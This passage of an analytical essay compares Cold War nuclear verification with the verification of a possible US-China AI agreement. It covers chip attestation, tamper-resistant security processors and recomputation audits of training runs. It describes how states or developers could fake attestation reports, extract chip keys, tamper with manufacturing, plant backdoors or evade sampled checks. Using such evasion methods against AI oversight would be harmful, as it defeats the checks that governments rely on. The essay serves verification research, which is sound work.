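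The experiment thus removed an obstacle that the American government had partly created. The Senate would probably not have approved the treaty while the administration still called the verification inadequate. It is less clear that the experiment made either side trust a shared tool, because each team measured both explosions with its own equipment placed nearby, and neither had to rely on a device that the other might have rigged. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Another Soviet participant, Evgeny Avrorin, said that trust between the two teams grew step by step.

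That kind of trust can also have effects beyond verification. In October 1991 Mikhailov attended one of the workshops that NRDC and others had organized for weapons scientists. The American physicist Thomas Neff proposed there that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea, and the resulting deal converted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, into reactor fuel.

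### The Geneva seismologists

The longest joint project began in 1976, ten years before the NRDC stations, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Seismologists from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries in the group designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. They did not have to decide whether it would be good enough for a treaty.

The group tested its design in three trials. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged basic readings, such as the arrival time and strength of each seismic wave, over the telecommunications network that weather services use. A second trial in 1991 added complete recordings of the ground's motion, so analysts in one country could check another country's interpretations. The third trial began in January 1995 and ran continuously, with stations sending data to a prototype international center in Virginia.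 Most of this information came from observatories that recorded earthquakes anyway, so governments revealed few secrets by sharing it.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, began only in 1994. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* notes that verification was again an obstacle, because a limit of zero is harder to check than one of 150 kilotons. But the diplomats could draw on a tested system. The treaty's global network includes 50 primary seismic stations that send data to an international center, much as in the third trial. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996, less than three years after talks began.

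The joint research clearly shaped the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took 20 years for a treaty to follow, and a good design did not settle the politics. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents still argued that small tests could escape detection. Von Hippel and colleagues say that the treaty has not entered into force because nine required states, including the United States, have not ratified it, but that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests. They gave no evidence against Russia, and the seismic evidence against China is ambiguous.

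### How an information barrier works

Unlike seismic monitoring, checking warheads requires inspectors to look inside a weapon. In 1989 NRDC and the Soviet Academy showed that warheads could be detected. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector picked up a nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea from up to 70 meters away. On the ship, American scientists measured the warhead's gamma rays with their own instrument. Detailed gamma-ray measurements can reveal what a warhead is made of, so a state is unlikely to allow them routinely.

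An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. It takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed the idea in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons even while its shape and composition were still secret. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons, so showing them the raw data would have spread weapons knowledge. In outline, a check works like this:

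1. The parties choose a few properties and a threshold for each. For example, the container must hold plutonium, the plutonium must be weapons-grade, with less than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, and its mass must exceed an agreed minimum.
2. The host puts a closed container in front of the detectors.
3. One detector records gamma rays, from which a computer works out the ratio of the isotopes. Others count neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240. The two results together give the total mass.
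4. The computer, in a shielded cabinet, compares each result with its threshold.
5. The inspector sees a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.
6. The system erases the measurements. If anyone opens the cabinet during the check, it shuts down.

The host worries that this machine will store or leak the secret data, and the inspector worries that it will turn on the green light whatever the container holds. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication, and each makes the other harder. The inspector would like to take the machine home after the measurement and dismantle it, but the host cannot let it leave once it has recorded a secret. If the machine stays with the host between visits, the host has plenty of time to alter it.

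One remedy is to build several identical machines and let the inspector choose at random one to use for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The second machine can leave because it has never been near a secret. Suppose there are ten machines and the host has rigged some of them. The host succeeds only if the inspector measures with a rigged machine and dismantles a clean one. Its best chance is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent, which it gets by rigging five. If the inspector dismantles two unused machines, the host's best chance falls to about 18 percent. These figures assume that the inspector would recognize an alteration, so the machine has to be simple enough to understand completely.

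In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative, which had simplicity as a main aim. Engineers from both countries built an information barrier from inexpensive, widely available parts, with a gamma-ray detector and a red and a green light. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so British engineers had to keep warhead data from their Norwegian partners. In a 2009 exercise, the countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state with a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt, and British staff played the inspectors.

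The British-Norwegian project is the closest nuclear precedent for building an AI verification device together. It showed that a mixed team can design such a device without sharing the secret it protects, and that the team has to plan for both kinds of distrust from the start. But Britain and Norway are allies, and neither relied on the device for protection from the other. The Trilateral Initiative did involve former enemies, and it produced working demonstrations and a draft legal agreement. Russia and the United States never placed any plutonium under the arrangement, though, and no government has had to rely on a jointly developed information barrier for its security.

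### Whether research or political will came first

Soviet leaders approved the seismic stations before they were set up. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 as his first arms control initiative. Two months later his adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, proposed an independent laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and declared, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." But he later recalled that he had already spoken with Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeev and had permission (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, 1997). When the Americans arrived, a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the authorities had approved the project to convince skeptics that a test ban could be verified, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The Soviet leadership already wanted a test ban and was using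 the research to persuade the other side.

A failed project from 1979 supports the same reading. During earlier talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then they had intervened in Afghanistan. Washington decided that its new controls on technology exports ruled out sending the equipment, even though the technical case for the station had not changed.

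Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University studies contacts between scientists on opposite sides of the Cold War. In Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, he counts limits on testing and the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the scientists' full or partial successes. He also lists causes outside their control, including the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy and popular protest in the United States. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. *The paradox of state strength (2009)* adds that after the Soviet system changed in 1989, supporters of disarmament were freer to promote their policies but less effective, because their influence had depended on a centralized state whose leader listened to them.

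Still, the research influenced political decisions. It gave American legislators a reason to vote for a moratorium that their president opposed, although Congress did not impose one until 1992, after the Soviet Union had ended. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles shows how the lack of a suitable tool can limit an agreement. It required the destruction of the missiles but not their warheads, and a Reagan administration official told the Senate that verifying the warheads' destruction would be too intrusive. Political will was abundant that year, but the treaty still covered roughly what acceptable inspection methods could verify.

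The nuclear record supports a modest version of the trust argument. Joint research did not bring unwilling governments to an agreement, and the Trilateral Initiative produced good engineering but no agreement. When governments did want an agreement, earlier research affected how much they could include and how quickly they could finish. For AI, this favors starting work on the tools before Washington and Beijing are ready to sign anything. The record is weaker evidence that they must do the work together, since the Soviet Union accepted the American method in the 1988 experiment even though that method began as a national project.

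### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference is that AI chips have many ordinary civilian uses. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls on high-end chips block harmless uses along with the military ones they target. They propose checking only very large computing projects, which would spare smaller users. Nuclear testing had a minor version of this problem. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for industrial purposes such as digging canals. A 1976 treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each individual blast, which worked because the explosions were rare and easy to detect. A data center may run thousands of legitimate jobs, and an inspector has to tell a forbidden one from the rest.

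Chinese and American scientists also know each other much better than their Cold War predecessors did. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. The two governments, however, held their first dedicated dialogue on AI only in May 2024. Evangelista, writing about nuclear weapons, likewise thinks contacts between Chinese and American arms control scientists are less "special" than the Soviet–American ones were. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the same access to their leaders. Another academic workshop would therefore provide little of what Mikhailov valued in 1988, though a meeting of engineers from the two security establishments might provide a good deal of it.

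For the choice of tools, the most important difference between nuclear testing and AI is how much a state can learn from outside. Seismic waves cross borders, so in 1988 Soviet instruments far from Nevada could check the reading of the American cable. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods of AI verification, and they say it is unclear how effective national intelligence work would be. An AI agreement would therefore depend much more on devices inside the other side's data centers, next to models and code that the owner fears losing. The information barriers are thus a closer precedent than the seismic stations or the 1988 experiment, but they are the part of the nuclear research that never became part of a treaty.

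## How a chip can report what it is running

Many data centers already contain a device that could check compliance with an AI agreement. Recent AI chips from Nvidia include a small security processor that can sign a report identifying the chip and the software it has loaded, which engineers call attestation. The underlying technology is common. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, Google uses on-chip security features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many multiplayer video games use a similar device to prevent cheating.

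Nvidia offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company, for example, may want proof that the protection is on before it uploads patient records. Under an AI agreement, the verifier would be in the hospital's position and the prover in the cloud company's. But a cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers, while a state that wants to cheat has a strong one.

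### From the factory to the signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how the system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 chip by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the hardware and comparing them with the company's patents. A check runs roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, the factory burns a private key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique, nobody can change it later, and only one processor inside the chip can read it. A private key produces signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check.
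2. When the chip starts, it runs its control firmware only if the code carries Nvidia's signature. It also takes a "measurement" of what it has loaded. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. Without this challenge, the prover could reply with a report saved from an earlier, honest start.
4. The chip signs a report on its measurements, tied to that number, with a key derived from its built-in identity.
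5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate that vouches for the chip's key. Another certificate vouches for that one, and so on up a chain that ends with Nvidia. The verifier also asks an online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved software.

The last step is useful only if the verifier knows what each measurement covers. A developer who had worked out the whole sequence still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, in a post titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

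The AI chip cannot provide this assurance alone, because it receives its work from a general-purpose processor (CPU) that needs its own protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two work together on Blackwell, the generation after the H100. An Intel CPU signs a report on the software environment, the Nvidia chip signs a report on itself, and the Nvidia chip releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks the CPU's protected environment also undermines the AI chip's protection. The verifier therefore has to trust two vendors, both American in this case.

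### What a valid report proves

Suppose the owner of a data center declares 10,000 chips and returns 10,000 valid reports. If nobody has broken the hardware's security, the verifier knows that the reports came from 10,000 genuine chips and that each one started with approved software, so the owner cannot have replaced the firmware with a version that hides work.

But a chip that receives no challenge sends no report, so there could be another 2,000 chips in the next room. The reports also don't show where the chips are, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A verifier can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known places, because no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.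 This method also relies on the chip's private key, and Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

A valid report reveals little about what a chip is being used for. The measurement covers the software loaded at the start, and the same drivers and libraries can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Confidential computing also makes the chip's use harder to discover by other means, because it encrypts the model and its data as they travel between chips.

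The two sides could tie a report to a particular workload by agreeing on a program that runs inside the protected mode and records what it does. In principle, the program could show that a training run stayed under a compute limit or left out a prohibited dataset. Ansari cites an assessment that nobody can yet verify workloads in this detail without looking at the customer's code or data.

Each report also describes only one start of the chip. The owner could restart it with different software after the check, so the verifier would have to send challenges often or have a reliable log of restarts.

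### Who holds the key and who holds the chip

The credibility of every attestation depends on its root of trust, a key and a circuit that the verifier has to accept without proof. With Nvidia's chips, the data center's owner physically holds the circuit and each chip's private key, while Nvidia controls the root key at the top of the certificate chain.

Someone who extracted the private key from one chip could sign false reports in that chip's name. Someone who controlled the vendor's signing keys could do much more, such as certify chips that do not exist or approve firmware that misreports what it is running. The vendor can also make honest reports fail by revoking certificates. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists "revoked" as a possible certificate status, so a government that could compel Nvidia to revoke certificates could make compliant data centers in China look like violators.

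| Data center | Controls the root key | Holds the chips | Who has reason to doubt the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, with Nvidia chips | American vendor | American owner | China, because vendor and owner could fake reports together |
| Chinese, with Nvidia chips | American vendor | Chinese owner | The United States, because the owner could attack the chips; China, because the vendor could revoke certificates or hide functions in the firmware |
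| Chinese, with Chinese chips | Chinese vendor | Chinese owner | The United States, because vendor and owner could fake reports together |

Nvidia's attestation gives the most assurance when American inspectors check Nvidia chips in China, because Nvidia has no obvious motive to help anyone in China cheat. It gives China far less assurance about American data centers, where most of the frontier training China would want to check takes place. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and American lawmakers have proposed requiring exported chips to reveal their location.

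The services around the chip also favor the vendor's side. Nvidia signs and hosts the reference values that a verifier needs for the final comparison. Nvidia says its remote checking service collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity, so a Chinese operator that used it would give an American company a running inventory of its hardware. A verifier can run Nvidia's checking software locally instead, but it still needs reference values signed by Nvidia.

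Outsiders cannot settle these doubts by studying the design, because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues could not establish for certain which of two processors on the H100 produces the attestation, because a talk about the technology and Nvidia's patents named different ones. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that users already trust. But a rival government has not agreed to trust that part, and it could hardly rule out hidden functions in a circuit that specialists cannot identify for certain.

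Publishing the design would not show whether the factory built it faithfully. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) examined the available safeguards from design through fabrication and found that no single technique provides sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) summarizes this finding as applying to a highly capable adversary. It lists several attacks from the survey, including malicious circuit blocks bought from other companies, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and swaps of one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. A software update cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use.

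The available tests for chip tampering are either fast or thorough. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that basic electrical tests are cheap but provide almost no assurance against a skilled modification that doesn't change how the chip normally behaves. X-ray imaging and stripping a chip layer by layer give strong evidence but are too slow and expensive to use on every chip.

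Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties to carry them out. Cankaya and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by monitoring from outside the chip, using devices that don't need a processor both sides trust.

Researchers published attacks in 2025 and 2026 showing that someone with physical access to a server can defeat secure hardware designed to withstand remote attackers. Nvidia's security model explicitly excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues note that such an attack is difficult and carries a high risk of destroying the chip. Those obstacles would be less of a deterrent to a state with thousands of chips to practice on than to a thief with one.

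### Stronger hardware

The most developed proposal for stronger hardware is the flexHEG, a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe in a three-part series. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. As Ansari summarizes the design, the security processor monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip. It can count operations without double-counting, record hashes of the training data, and show that certain operations did not take place. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

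Separating the security processor from the AI chip has a political advantage. Aarne and Petrie observe that manufacturers often build security features so tightly into their proprietary systems that a government could not easily require other companies to copy them. A separate processor with a published design could be used with chips from different manufacturers, who could keep their own designs secret.

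The drawback is that everything has to pass through one device. Ansari points out that this processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much this setup would slow the AI chip. Its designers are confident some version is feasible but expect early versions to have weaker security. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, while Ansari reports that very strong physical protection could take several years.

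Petrie has also proposed spreading the security across the AI chip itself. Each of about 10,000 small blocks would control an essential part of the chip and stop it unless the block regularly received a signed authorization. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would have room for circuits to protect against attacks that tamper with their power supply or measure their power use. This design would also require a new chip, and it is better suited to blocking work than to reporting it.

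Ansari argues that the enclosure should be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find later, but does not have to be impossible to open. A state with a specialized laboratory could probably break into individual chips, but opening thousands of them one by one would be implausibly expensive. Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard for a cap on training compute, because a cheater would need many chips to exceed the cap by much. It is too weak for a rule against smuggling models out, since one compromised chip may be enough.

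Tamper evidence also doesn't help if someone altered the chips before they were sealed in. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state, since a backdoor planted during design or manufacturing can spread through an entire production run.

Seals only work if people inspect them. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chips and random visits to check that the registered owner still has each device and that nobody has tampered with it. The devices could also log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. With a registry, inspectors could compare the number of chips that answer challenges with the number that factories produced, which they cannot do with attestation alone.

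Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. The table gives the ratings that matter most for attestation.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers and factories | Deployable now |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Attestation built on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires research and development |
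| Proof of what a workload did, using protected modes | Requires research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG reports | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative |

"Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "requires research and development" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests. Ansari marked down protected modes partly because they could not yet cover several AI chips working together, a reason that already looks dated. On Blackwell, confidential computing covers systems with several chips and encrypts the links between them. But frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips, so someone would still have to show that the protection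 works across a whole cluster.

Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. A project that began in late 2026 would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. An agreement needed before then would have to rely on inspections, commercial attestation and devices added to existing chips.

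### What the two countries would do together

Joint work on attestation would have to begin with the keys. If a company in one country holds the root key, the other country has to trust that company and its government. The two countries could instead require each chip's certificate to carry a signature from both of them, so that neither could certify a fake chip alone. Observers from both countries would also need to be present when the factory creates the chips' private keys, to make sure nobody keeps copies.

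Dual signatures would give each country a veto, though. Beijing could refuse to certify a new Nvidia chip, or Washington a Chinese one. The veto would do more harm if the chip needed a license to operate than if it still ran without a certificate and the refusal only led to a dispute under the agreement. According to Ansari, proposals to put training runs under several governments' control have no prototype and leave open what happens when a signatory fails to respond.

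To avoid sharing keys, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design and manufacture its own security processor to the same specification, with everything passing through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. In their illustration, the extra processor might raise the cost from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs. The joint team would write the specification and design the comparison mechanism, while the blocs would develop the processors in parallel.

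Shared design review is more realistic for a small security processor than for a whole AI chip. If the security functions stayed inside Nvidia's chips, the company would have to open its most valuable designs to a rival's engineers, whereas a separate processor could start from an open design such as OpenTitan. Reviewers would have to choose the cryptographic methods before production starts, because a flaw in a method built into the circuits can only be fixed by replacing the hardware. Both governments would want a say in that choice, given suspicions about American encryption standards.

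The last part of the joint work would happen at the factory. Aarne and Petrie want to test a random sample of finished devices. They also want someone other than the manufacturer to test every security processor, with the chips assigned to laboratories at random. Customers would also receive devices at random, so that a cheater who produced a bad batch could not arrange to buy it. Independent researchers could obtain samples to attack, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for finding ways to compromise the production line.

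These measures combine as Ilhan and colleagues recommend, and they require much less disclosure than a joint design. An inspector who takes a random device away for imaging needs to know what the security processor should look like, but not how the AI chip beside it works.

### Accelerators made in China

An agreement that covered only Nvidia's chips would leave out the accelerators that Chinese companies design. If those chips had their own attestation, with a Chinese company holding the root key, American inspectors would have to trust that company, just as Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia when checking its chips in the United States. Neither government could reasonably demand that the other trust its vendor.

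With a common security processor, Nvidia and its Chinese competitors would each attach the same published design to their own accelerators, and both governments would check samples. For chips already in use, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and government registries, followed by a recall to fit some of the chips with the security processor. They admit that a government might be able to make its companies falsify their records, so a census of Chinese-made chips would need evidence beyond Chinese records.

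Newly made chips are easier to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a system that tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, and halts production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. This is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this may change because China is investing heavily in its own production. Some experts describe Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas, while others report that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

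As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a country with its own factories can make chips without a security processor. American inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese chip factories, and China would expect the same access to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's main manufacturer is TSMC, so a reciprocal deal would put Chinese inspectors inside plants in Taiwan. That access may be harder to negotiate than any part of the chip's design.

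## How a developer can prove what it trained

A signed report from a chip identifies the software the chip loaded, but it reveals little about the model the chip then trained. A developer can support claims about training more directly by keeping records of the run and letting a verifier repeat randomly chosen parts of it, a method called recomputation. If the repeated parts match the records, the verifier has good reason to believe the rest. Recomputation can confirm that a declared run happened as described, but it cannot find a run the developer never declared, so verifiers also need sensors or network devices that reveal unexplained activity.

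### Commitments

Recomputation is useful only if the developer cannot change its records after learning which parts the verifier will check. But the developer does not want to hand over all its data and weights in advance. Instead, it can make a commitment by giving the verifier only a hash of each file, the same kind of fingerprint that a chip uses to report its software. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so if the developer later has to show a file, the verifier can hash it and check that the result matches the original hash.

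A plain hash can reveal which file was hashed if the file is easy to guess. A verifier who suspected that a developer had used a certain public dataset could hash that dataset and look for a match. Developers can prevent this by adding secret random bits, called a salt, before hashing. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a protocol from Shenzhen University, adds 256 such bits to each record.

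A long training run produces many records, so the developer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single "root" hash remains. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that developers sign this root. To show later that a record was among those hashed, the developer reveals it and one neighboring hash at each level, which is 20 hashes for a million records.

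A commitment proves only that the records have not changed since the developer committed to them. A developer can commit to false records, so the verifier has to repeat some of the training.

### One training run from start to audit

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the program processes a batch of data and slightly adjusts the model's weights. Xia and colleagues designed their protocol for customers who pay an outside company to adapt a model for them. Applied to a developer under an AI agreement, it would work like this:

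1. Before training, the developer commits to its code, settings, data and starting weights.
2. During training, it commits to a record of every step and regularly saves a snapshot.
3. After the last step, it seals the run by giving the verifier the root hash.
4. The verifier then draws the steps to check, using random numbers that did not exist before the seal.
5. For each chosen step, the verifier loads the nearest earlier snapshot, runs the training forward to that step and compares the result with the record.

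Besides the weights, a snapshot has to contain the running averages of earlier adjustments kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. It also has to include the state of the random number generator and the run's position in both the dataset and the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment. Without these, even an honest run could come out differently when the verifier repeats it.

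Snapshots take up a lot of storage. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained in 80,957 steps with a snapshot every 100 steps. At ten bytes per parameter, each snapshot takes about 16 gigabytes, and the full set takes about 13 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would need ten terabytes for every snapshot. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by drawing the segments to check at the end of each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the other snapshots.

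The random numbers must be unpredictable, because a developer who could predict them would falsify only the steps that nobody was going to check. Xia and colleagues take them from a public service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. Two governments that distrusted any outside service could produce the numbers themselves. Each would commit to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers and use the sum. Neither could steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. Cankaya and colleagues rely on coin-flip protocols of this sort in their monitoring device.

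### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The verifier therefore catches at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues give this example for records of data-center traffic, but the formula applies to any large set of records. The same 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, but more are needed when a smaller fraction is false. For a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false record, the verifier needs about 230 checks if 1 percent of the records are false, 2,300 if 0.1 percent are, and 23,000 if 0.01 percent are.

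For a small number of records, the verifier can use an exact formula. If *f* of *N* records are false and the verifier checks *k* different ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *f*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5 percent chance of finding a single false step, a 23 percent chance if five are false and a 41 percent chance if ten are.

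To repeat one training step, the verifier may have to start from the last snapshot before it and repeat dozens of earlier steps, so the number of checks can be a poor guide to the computation required. In the Open-1B run, 3,200 randomly chosen steps would fall into nearly all of the roughly 810 intervals between snapshots, and the verifier would repeat most of the training. It makes more sense to treat each interval as one record. If the verifier repeated 100 of the 810 intervals, or 12 percent of the run, it would have about a 65 percent chance of catching a developer that had falsified eight of them.

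Random sampling is weakest when a single false step can hide a large violation. If the weights jump in one step to values from undeclared training, every later step can still replay correctly from those values. The verifier should therefore also check the steps where the weights changed most.

Xia and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which the verifier ranks steps by unusual changes in the weights or in the model's error and checks more of the suspicious ones. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the suspicious group included 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the size of the adjustments, but only 1 of the 15 steps they had skipped. On a smaller model, the ranking shortened audits by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered adjustments, but lengthened them by 38 percent in a test with skipped steps. They also set the number of checks knowing which steps were false,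 which a real verifier would not know. The ranking is a useful supplement to random checks, but relying on it alone would be risky.

### From proof-of-learning to proof of training data

Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer hands over an encrypted series of snapshots of the model's weights, along with the optimizer state and a list of the data used between snapshots. The verifier reruns the training for some intervals, starting with those where the weights changed most, and rejects the proof if a result differs too much from the next snapshot.

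Other researchers soon described attacks on the method. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 security analysis by Fang and colleagues as a reason to be careful about what a successful replay proves. Baker and colleagues also warn that a prover might fake results it never computed. The verifier has to accept approximate matches, which makes forgery somewhat easier. The developer can also choose the starting point, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out that the "starting" weights could come from a model the developer had already trained on private data.

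*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes adapting proof-of-learning to enforce rules on large training runs. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of its code, data batches and model snapshots. A verifier could use the transcript to establish what kind of data the developer used, how the final model performs on certain tests and whether the settings complied with the rules. The checks would run on a special cluster, so the developer would not have to disclose the transcript.

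Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added two defenses in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) and called the result proof of training data. First, the developer commits in advance to the run's random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. This stops the developer from searching for choices that would make a forgery easier. *OVIG* (2026) also limits the developer's choices by fixing the order of the data before training, so that both sides can work out which batch belongs to which step.

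The second defense works because a model temporarily fits the data it was just trained on unusually well. The verifier can test whether a snapshot does better than expected on the batches the developer says came just before it. If it does not, the developer probably trained on something else. In experiments, the two defenses and the paper's other checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

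Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that such a test shows that the developer used the declared data, but not that it used nothing else. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a trigger. A developer can plant one with only a few examples. A few undeclared examples would make no difference to compliance with a cap on training compute, but they could violate a ban on training with particular biological data.

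### Why the same computation gives different results

Comparing a repeated segment with the record is hard because AI chips often produce different answers to the same calculation. They round numbers after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8 and then adds 100, it rounds the sum to 101. An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of circuits, and another type of chip, or the same chip under a different workload, may combine the parts in another order.

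In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a large language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can accumulate over the run. In *Hawkeye*, Badash and colleagues (2026) warn that this can lead to different final weights and behavior. Verifiers therefore repeat short segments of the training, each starting from a recorded snapshot, and compare the results. *SciCheck* measures how far the repeated segment ends from the recorded weights and compares that distance with how far the weights moved during the segment.

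One solution is to accept any result within a margin of error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to training, and *TAO* (2025) applies it to finished models, with a separate margin for each operation. The margin has to be wide enough to allow for the small differences that arise even when the developer is honest, but narrow enough to expose cheating.

Karvonen and colleagues tested how well this works when a company runs a finished model for customers. The model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. For each token, the model scores the candidates, and the program adds random numbers to the scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. A verifier using the same model and random seed should almost always pick the same token, and in the experiments more than 98 percent matched. When the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the company's token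 scored below its own. Rounding noise mostly matters when two candidates are nearly tied, whereas a different model can produce larger gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set with honest runs.

With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a compressed copy that stored its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. A second version, which compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. Small changes were harder to detect. For one model, the basic method could reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the answers when both sides used the same setup, but not when the honest runs came from two types of Nvidia chip. An agreement that accepted many American and Chinese chips would presumably have to allow for even more variation.

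These results concern finished models, so they cannot show that a developer was honest about a training run. They would help a verifier check an operator's claim that its data center is only answering customers' questions, not training models.

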